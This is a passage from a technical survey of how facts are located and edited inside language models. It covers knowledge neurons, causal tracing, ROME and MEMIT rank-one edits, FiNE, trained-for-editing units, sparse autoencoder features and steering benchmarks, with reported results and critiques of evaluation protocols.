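Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that such results do not show that neurons store facts. They applied the same search to a rule of English grammar, that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, they found the same neuron for the plural words in every determiner-noun pairing they tried, and another for the singular words in 93 percent of pairings with "this" and 75 percent with "that". By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

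Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often with plurals, but English also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", or tendencies of words to appear together, and that these patterns match neither grammatical rules nor facts.

They also found that editing the neurons rarely changes the model's decision. Zeroing them reversed the choice between the right and wrong determiner in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They criticize the weight edits of Meng and colleagues too. After such an edit moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

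The grammar experiment is a good argument against inferring stored facts from the search alone, because the search succeeds even when there is no fact to find. The low rate of reversed decisions is weaker evidence, because a model might store the same fact in several places. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on what it calls degenerate knowledge neurons, where separate subsets can each express the same fact. If one subset is enough, zeroing another would not change the answer.

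Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, keep the idea of knowledge neurons but reject the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of them. For every fact they ran the search separately on each paraphrase and computed a consistency score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two paraphrases}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

In Llama-3-8B, three search methods all classed 77 percent of facts as inconsistent. That percentage depends on the cut-off, but scores were low on both sides of it, averaging 0.03 for inconsistent facts and less than 0.2 for consistent ones.

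Chen and colleagues erased facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing, then asked about the same facts in other words. The erasure carried over with a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on a small sample of ordinary text and lowered the locality score from 0.90 to 0.50.

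Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons involved depend on the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones are used. Some of the inconsistency could also come from errors in the search. Three methods agree, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but all three might share a weakness. Either way, a user who finds a fact's neurons from a single prompt has probably found too few to erase the fact.

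### Rewriting a neuron's output

More recent neuron edits combine a simple search with a learned direction. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, present a method called FiNE, which scores each neuron by its direct contribution to the old answer's word:

$$c_i = n_i\,(u_o \cdot v_i)$$

Here u_o is the word vector of the old answer, so the method explicitly looks for neurons that promote that answer. It selects about 20 per fact, excluding the last few layers because edits there made the text repetitive. It then learns a separate vector z_j to add to each selected column, so that the new answer becomes likely and the model's predictions for the earlier words of the prompt stay the same. The resulting edit is Δh(x) = Σ n_j(x) z_j.

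Pan and colleagues compared FiNE with knowledge neurons and with ROME, the rank-one method that Meng and colleagues used to change the Eiffel Tower's location in a model. The table gives the results, in percent, for made-up changes to facts in Llama-3-8B.

| Method | New answer given | New answer given when the subject has another name | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
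| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Knowledge neurons | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

Knowledge-neuron edits did worse than no edit, so their locality score means little. FiNE succeeded as often as ROME and left far more of the subject's other facts unchanged. Results on GPT-J and Llama-2-7B followed the same pattern. But on questions whose answers follow logically from the new fact, FiNE scored 22.4 percent on Llama-3-8B, barely more than the unedited model's 21.7 percent.

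When Pan and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons with random ones, the edit still succeeded in 85.6 percent of cases on GPT-J, 98.9 percent on Llama-2 and 100 percent on Llama-3. Learned vectors can evidently produce a new answer from almost any active neurons, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited neurons stored the fact. With random neurons, the method also kept most of its advantage over ROME in locality. Searching for neurons made a clearer difference when the subject appeared under another name, raising accuracy on GPT-J from 60.8 to 90.6 percent.

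Pan and colleagues present the small size of FiNE's edit as a sign of its precision, but whether it is smaller than ROME's depends on how size is measured. In Llama-2-7B, FiNE changes about 97,000 parameters, while ROME changes all 45 million in one matrix. But ROME's change has rank one, so about 15,000 numbers are enough to specify it, fewer than FiNE's 97,000.

The locality test also favors FiNE. Nearly all its questions are about a different relation of the same subject, and fewer than 1 percent are about a different subject. For an edit to the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the top neuron in GPT-J promotes "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". This neuron probably fires for other Indian people too, so rewriting its column could also change their citizenship, which the test would rarely detect.

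### Training neurons for editing

All these methods edit neurons in models that were trained without regard to editing. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) instead trains a model whose units should be easier to edit. Each feed-forward unit computes two numbers, A and B, by passing two separate projections of its input through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Half the units output AB, which is high only when both A and B are high. The others output A(1 − B), which is high only when A is high and B is low.

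Two penalties during training push these numbers towards clear decisions. One favours sparse units by penalising large values of A and B. The other favours crisp units, whose values are close to 0 or 1, by penalising v(1 − v) for each value v. On its own, the crispness penalty ruined the model. The average penalty for a unit with mean μ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

A detector that is 1 on half of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 1 also has zero penalty, and training drifted towards such constants until only 2 percent of the values were both crisp and responsive to the input. Oskin fixed this by adding a penalty for any value whose variance falls below 0.003, which is low enough to spare a detector that fires on 1 percent of tokens. With a further change that lets each unit blend in some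 ordinary nonlinearity, 78 percent of the values were crisp and responsive. The model performed about as well as a conventional one of the same size, but both had only 125 million parameters and Oskin trained each version once.

Oskin compared the effects of editing single units in the two models. Each edit added a multiple of a word's vector to one unit's output column, with the multiple adjusted so that every edit promoted its word equally. Oskin measured damage by the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions differ from the original's, at positions where the unit does not fire. In layers 6 to 8, counting from zero, edits to the new units did 184 times less damage than edits to conventional neurons. The ratio was 52 in the last three layers and only 1.4 in the first three.

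The ratios are large only when the positions where the unit fires are left out. Over all positions, the divergence was 0.019 for the new units and 0.026 for conventional neurons, a ratio of 1.4. Training for crispness therefore makes an edit more concentrated but not much smaller overall. The additive formula predicts this, since a gate that is almost exactly zero on most inputs adds almost nothing there. Units whose outputs a person could easily name did not give cleaner edits and tended to leak more.

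The model still spread a concept over many units, even though the units were crisp. Zeroing any one of the AB units typically had almost no effect, but zeroing all of them clearly damaged the model's predictions. Changing one concept meant editing a median of 562 units that fired together. Oskin then trained another version with a penalty on correlations between units. In this version, editing a single unit could be enough to change a concept, and the damage elsewhere was 20 to 140 times smaller. Performance on standard tests did not get worse, but the proportion of crisp, responsive values fell to 62 percent.

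The two-number design also allows an edit that fires only when two conditions hold together. Oskin took the mean difference between hidden states from texts with and without the concept "king" and used it as the direction that A detects, then did the same for "France" and B. On new texts, the product AB peaked at 0.35 when both concepts were present and was 0 when either was missing. The experiment measured only the unit's activation, so it shows that the unit can detect the two concepts together, but it didn't test whether the edit would change the model's text as intended.

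Oskin claims that a conventional neuron cannot represent such a condition, because it adds its inputs together before applying the nonlinear function. But it can come close with a bias term. If each concept contributes a signal of 1 when present, ReLU(king + France − 1) gives 0 for either alone and 1 for both. The difference appears when one signal is unusually strong. A "king" signal of 2 would activate the conventional neuron without any mention of France, whereas A cannot exceed 1, so the product stays near zero as long as B does.

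## Rewriting a fact with a rank-one change to the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method behind the Eiffel Tower edit, makes a rank-one change to a down-projection matrix. Meng and colleagues choose the key and the direction of the change so that the matrix stores one new fact and its outputs for other subjects change as little as possible.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, an experiment that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the input no longer identifies the building and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first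 run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. States in the top layers at the prompt's last token had large effects, which was expected so close to the output. States in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also had large effects, which was surprising. Resetting the layer 15 state at that token raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

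Meng and colleagues then reset only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers at a time because resetting a single layer had a negligible effect. At the last subject token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect was 1.6 points. They infer that middle feed-forward layers look up a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some facts do not fit this account. For example, when GPT-2 XL was prompted for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", which is not at the end of the name.

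### Computing the edit

ROME first computes a key for the subject. Let k(x), written as n(x) in earlier formulas, be the list of neuron activations that enters the down-projection W. Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", record the activations at the last token, and average them to get k\*. Averaging over random texts makes the key depend less on what comes before the name.

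The next step is to find a value v\*, the output that the layer should produce for this key. With the model's weights held fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector that makes "Rome" likely when it replaces the layer's usual output at the last subject token. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

Finally, ROME stores the pair in the matrix. Meng and colleagues assume that training made W the least-squares fit between existing keys K and values V, so that it minimises ‖WK − V‖². They look for a new matrix Ŵ that minimises the same error subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. With C = KKᵀ, the old and new matrices satisfy

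$$W C = V K^{\top}, \qquad \hat W C = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

where Λ is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier) that enforces the constraint. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives a rank-one change:

$$\hat W - W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}$$

Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*) \cdot k_*}$$

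Multiplying the change by an input's key k(x) gives the vector that the edit adds to the hidden state:

$$\Delta h(x) = \underbrace{(v_* - W k_*)}_{d}\;\underbrace{\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k(x)}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}}_{g(x)}$$

The direction d is the desired value minus the value the matrix gave before. The original keys K are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation vectors on Wikipedia text. They need C only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels in the gate. The whole edit takes about two seconds in GPT-2 XL.

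### Which prompts open the gate

When k(x) equals k\*, the numerator equals the denominator, so the gate is 1 and the layer outputs exactly v\*. For other inputs, the gate depends on which activations they share with the Eiffel Tower's key, k\*, and C determines how much each shared activation counts. Dividing C by the number of samples gives the average product of each pair of activations on ordinary text, so C's inverse gives less weight to neurons that are active on almost all text.

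Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have average squared activations of 9 and 0.1. The Eiffel Tower's key is (3, 1), and another text's key is (3, 0), which matches it only on the commonly active neuron. The gate on that text is 1/11, or about 0.09, with C, compared with 9/10, or 0.9, without it.

The gate is also small on average over ordinary text. If C is the average of kkᵀ over that text, the mean squared gate is

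$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] = \frac{1}{k_* \cdot C^{-1}k_*}$$

and no other rank-one edit with a gate of 1 at k\* has a smaller one. The quantity k · C⁻¹k averages to the number of neurons in the layer. As a rough guide, then, a subject with a typical key in a layer of 16,384 neurons would have a root-mean-square gate of 1/128. Related subjects can have much larger gates, because their keys resemble k\* more than ordinary text does.

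The table continues the Eiffel Tower example with invented gate values. We assume that Rome and Paris are the only candidates, that the full edit adds 12 to the log-odds of Rome, and that this increase is proportional to the gate value.

| Prompt | Gate | Log-odds of Rome | Probability of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 1.00 | −5 → 7 | 0.7% → 99.9% |
| To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | 0.90 | −5 → 5.8 | 0.7% → 99.7% |
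| The Louvre is in the city of | 0.15 | −5 → −3.2 | 0.7% → 3.9% |
| For their honeymoon they flew to | 0.01 | 0 → 0.12 | 50% → 53% |

The model still places the Louvre in Paris, although Rome is now almost six times as likely as before. With a gate above 0.42, the model would place the Louvre in Rome too.

The gate cannot distinguish between questions about the same subject. Models such as GPT-J process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the token "Tower" contains nothing about the words that follow. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore produce the same key, and ROME adds the same vector in both cases. Whether the model still names the same designer depends entirely on v\*. This may explain why ROME changed so many of the subject's other facts in the comparison by Pan and colleagues.

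The edit largely fails to carry over to reversed questions. A prompt that asks for the famous iron tower in Rome does not contain the name "Eiffel Tower", so none of its tokens has a key close to k\*. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that published editing methods for left-to-right models gain less than three points on a test of reversed questions.

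In the original benchmark, ROME combined generalisation and locality better than the other methods tested. Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 records that each contain a false fact, rewordings of it, and questions about similar subjects. After single ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent when the question was reworded. On similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the edit's new answer in 78.9 percent of cases, compared with 83.0 percent before editing. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change did about as well on similar subjects (78.6 percent) but scored only 47.9 percent on rewordings.

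These percentages measure only how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. Its average lead was 99.4 percentage points on the original wording and 74.1 on rewordings, a drop one would expect if a new context lowers the gate somewhat. The percentages also don't reflect faults in the generated text. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

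### Storing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new facts. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts as columns, and let R hold the differences between the values wanted and the values that W gives. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together, which gives

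$$\Delta W = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^{\top}]$$

The number λ sets the weight given to the old facts. Each column of R is the edit direction for one fact, and each direction has its own gate. The term K₁K₁ᵀ corrects for overlap between the new keys, which matters if one batch changes the stored locations of both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre.

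With a single new fact, the gate at k\* is q/(1 + q), where q = k\* · C₀⁻¹k\*. If q is 4, the layer makes 80 percent of the intended change. ROME always makes the full change at the edited layer, and Meng and colleagues suggest this is why ROME generalises better when there are few edits.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if added to the hidden state at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that vector, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until it edits layer 8 to supply the rest. Recomputing is necessary because each edit changes the keys in the layers above. It also lets the edits to later layers make up part of any shortfall.

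The table gives the original results, in percent, for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. ROME made its edits one after another.

| Method | New answer ahead | New answer ahead, reworded | Similar subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME scored no better than random choice between the two answers. It worked well for up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. Fine-tuning scored highly on new answers but made the model's text extremely repetitive, while MEMIT kept it about as varied as the original model's. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 percent on the three measures. A later method, AlphaEdit, constrains the update further to protect existing knowledge.

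### Does tracing show where to edit?

Causal tracing and editing success agree on average. In GPT-2 XL, ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two also agree for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

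Larger tracing effects were not associated with greater editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored edits on rewordings and similar subjects. They also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Much of the variance was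 therefore left to explain, but tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

These results undermine the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. They also weaken the inference that if editing a layer changes a fact, that layer must have stored it. Pan and colleagues' success with randomly chosen neurons casts doubt on the same inference.

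Tracing can still show which hidden states carry information about a fact while the model answers. Hase and colleagues accept its evidence that the last subject token matters. ROME does better on average at that token than at others, though they would also like to see this tested fact by fact.

An edit can work in the wrong layer because a vector added to the running sum at layer 6 can outweigh what layer 15 contributes. Hase and colleagues state the hypothesis this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. The hypothesis is still puzzling because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

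Newer models show a similar pattern. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models of similar size. Diffusion language models fill in masked words in any order and can use text on both sides. In all four models, feed-forward modules in the early to middle layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. In the diffusion models, the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

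### Scores under realistic questioning

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether near-perfect benchmark scores mean that an edited model would answer a user correctly. They built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering datasets, and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Six methods averaged 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 percent under the usual protocol. Scores varied widely between methods. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5 percent and MEMIT 55.2 percent, while GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, scored 1.2 percent.

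The usual protocol made the test easier in four ways:

- The test question had the same wording as the edit, with no instructions before it.
- The tester supplied the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicted each next one, a practice called teacher forcing.
- The tester cut the output off at the length of the correct answer.
- The score was the share of matching tokens, so a partly wrong answer earned credit.

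The correct answer to "Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. If a model began its answer with "Albert", teacher forcing would still give it "Wilhelm" as context for the next word, so it could still get most of the credit, whereas in real use it would continue from "Albert".

Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions to measure the effect of each feature. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. Scores are in percent. WISE is another method that stores edits in a separate memory.

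| Protocol | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The sizes of the steps are more informative than the final figures, since ROME scored 69.1 percent on this model in the full experiment. Removing the cut-off lowered ROME's score more than the other three changes combined. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

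Whether this counts as a failed edit depends on the purpose of the test. A user reads the whole answer, so 55.6 percent is closer to what a user would experience, but 78.3 percent is the better estimate of how often the new fact took hold. ROME's design may contribute to the repetition, because it optimises v\* to make the new answer likely and does nothing to make the model stop afterwards. The added vector also stays in the hidden state at the subject's last token, where attention can read it again at every later word.

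The protocol also inflated scores on the older benchmarks, though by less on CounterFact, where ROME's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 99.9 to 87.7 percent under realistic testing. CounterFact was probably less affected partly because its answers are short. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact facts have single-token answers under Llama's tokenizer, and teacher forcing and partial credit cannot raise the score when there is only one token to predict.

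All these figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 successive edits with ROME, accuracy on the QAEdit questions was only about 0.1 percent.

Edits may fail under new wording partly because of the key. Guo and colleagues studied two diffusion language models in which the key at the subject also depends on how the question phrases the relation, so an edit made from one sentence can miss a paraphrase. To broaden the key, they kept ROME's form of update but averaged the key over several versions of the statement, some with parts of the relation masked. They also added a second key for the reversed fact. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream-7B. On QAEdit, 32.5 and 44.6 percent of previously wrong answers, respectively, became at least partly correct, a looser standard than Yang and colleagues applied.

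## Turning sparse features up or down

A neuron fires on several kinds of text, and a rank-one edit partly applies to subjects that resemble its target. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a different set of units, called features, which training pushes to be active on as few inputs as possible. If a feature fires only where its concept is present, scaling it does not affect other text. Experiments with such edits have had mixed results, which depend largely on how the researchers chose the features and whether they wanted to remove something from the output or add it.

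### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE encodes a hidden state h as feature activations c and decodes them into an approximation ĥ = W₂c + b₂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_0$$

where ‖c‖₀ is the number of active features. Each active feature costs λ, so activating one more is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ. Most of the experiments below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models. Their encoders replace ReLU with a function called JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 2, an input of 2.1 stays 2.1 and an input of 1.9 becomes 0. An ordinary ReLU would let the 1.9 through, so a weak match would still open the gate of an edit.

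Edits use a feature's decoder direction f_i, not the encoder row that detects the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen explain in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that an encoder row has to distinguish its feature from other signals, so it may reflect more than the feature itself.

An SAE is trained without concept labels, so someone must work out afterwards what each feature represents. The features also depend partly on chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. A feature for anger may therefore be part of one workable way to divide up the hidden state, rather than a unit the model relies on.

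### From a concept to an edit

To edit a concept, a researcher first looks for candidate features, either by comparing activations on text with and without the concept or by searching the labels on Neuronpedia, a website where language models have described features from the text that activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen used tags written by people, such as "baseball", on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each feature, they predicted that a post had the tag if the share of its tokens on which the feature was active passed a threshold, then scored the predictions for precision and recall. A feature for one baseball team would miss many posts with the tag, and a feature for sport in general would fire on many posts without it, so both would score badly.

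*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores for a concept gave suboptimal results across several steering methods and tasks. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and those whose directions resembled that of a linear classifier for the concept tended to steer about equally well. A short list of top scorers can therefore leave out useful features.

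The next step is to scale, clamp or zero the chosen activations. A clamp can also be applied only where a feature is active. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a test on removing hazardous biology knowledge. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes this test as setting the chosen features to negative values only where they are active, which strongly suppresses the concept without editing tokens where the features are inactive.

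Finally, the decoder turns the changed activations back into a hidden state. Jørgensen and Hansen add the reconstruction error h − ĥ to this state, so it differs from the original only by the intended change. Other researchers leave out the error term, or skip the reconstruction and add f_i directly to the original hidden state. Different experiments therefore do not always test the same edit.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

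A feature that fires on a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They first multiply the feature's normalised decoder direction by the vocabulary's word vectors, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they compute

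$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

The output score is P after the edit minus P before it. For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is close to the rise in its probability.

One feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not produce the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". Steering with it at the right strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

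Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues steered only with features whose output score was at least 0.9, the 20 tokens appeared an average of 1.1 to 1.4 times in each short text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 times when they used all features. The filter also helped when they used only late layers, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting later layers. But the output score and the count rely on the same 20 tokens, so some improvement is almost inevitable. Having an independent judge assess the text is a stronger test.

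### Removing facts

Erasing a fact only requires removing a contribution that is already there, so a feature that fires on the prompt is a natural target. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using facts such as the location of Heaton Park in Manchester. Zeroing the single most active feature in the hidden state after the feed-forward part cut the probability of the right answer by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of zeroing a neuron. Zeroing every feature whose activation exceeded 30 percent of the maximum cut it by about 85 percent, 1.9 times the drop from a similar selection of neurons.

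The comparison favours features in two ways. First, to remove features, Chen and colleagues replace the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, whereas to remove neurons they only set them to zero. Some of the drop from removing features may therefore come from what the SAE failed to capture. Running the model on the reconstruction with no feature removed would show how much. Second, the hidden state contains what all the earlier layers have added, so one feature can combine the output of many neurons.

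A second experiment avoids the first of these problems because it only measures activations. Chen and colleagues varied the share of facts in the input that came from five relations, and recorded the activity of the features and neurons linked to those relations. The neurons were active on average even when the input contained no such facts, and their activity changed little as the share rose. The features' activity rose steadily with the share. This is evidence that the features are more selective than the neurons, at least between whole relations.

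Chen and colleagues then used features to edit the model's weights permanently, a method they call FeatureEdit. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, wrote six questions about each, and fine-tuned the models to learn them. To erase a fact, they decode each of its features separately to see which feed-forward activations it involves, then set the corresponding down-projection weights to zero. They describe this as removing individual weights, although their formula appears to remove whole columns. The table gives approximate results.

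| Measure | Neuron edit | FeatureEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails on the private question | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Model fails when the question is reworded | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Model answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The largest gains are on reworded questions and unrelated questions. The first two rows alone would be weak evidence, because a ruined model also fails to give private facts. The neuron results are hard to explain, because after the neuron edit the model still answered three quarters of the reworded private questions but only a fifth of the unrelated ones. The model had only just learned the private facts through fine-tuning, which might have made them unusually robust. FeatureEdit did much better, but a locality of 0.7 and a 10 percent change in perplexity are substantial side effects for a method meant to remove specific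 facts.

### Changing one attribute of a city

A feature can strongly affect an answer without being specific to it. If one feature stood for Paris as a whole, zeroing it would make "France" much less likely, but also "French" and "Europe". The benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity while the others stay the same.

In the version used by SAEBench, the SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". Training then finds a binary mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The aim might be for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how well the others are preserved. The overall score is the average of the two. Copying the entire hidden state would change every attribute, and *MIB* (2025), another benchmark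 that includes this task, reports that this baseline fails completely.

In the original study, each of several methods left most attributes entangled with the continent, and country and language were also hard to separate. *MIB*, however, finds general evidence that country, continent and language can be separated, although less clearly in Llama-3.

Later results for SAEs are moderate. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. One configuration averaged 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, or 0.717 overall. This means roughly three in ten intended changes failed, as did about a quarter of the checks that other attributes stayed the same. The mask that selected the features was also trained for this task, so someone who picks features by their labels will probably do worse.

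The score also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) briefly fine-tuned existing SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its hidden states. This raised RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered them for SAEs that keep a fixed number of top features. SAEs trained from the start to preserve predictions did so about as well as the others but separated attributes worse. An SAE can therefore reconstruct faithfully without having features that are easy to edit. It is also unclear how far these scores apply to other models, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that SAEBench's RAVEL data are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

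A perfect isolation score is not always desirable in a fact edit. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so an edited model that still placed it in Europe would pass this isolation test but fail a propagation test. RAVEL is better understood as a measure of whether attributes such as country and continent can be changed separately, since a user who can do that can still choose to change both.

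### The dispute over steering

In steering, the concept is usually absent from the prompt, and the edit has to introduce it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at this task on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and used each method to introduce them into the models' answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

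They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own method, ReFT-r1, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both tasks. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
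|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
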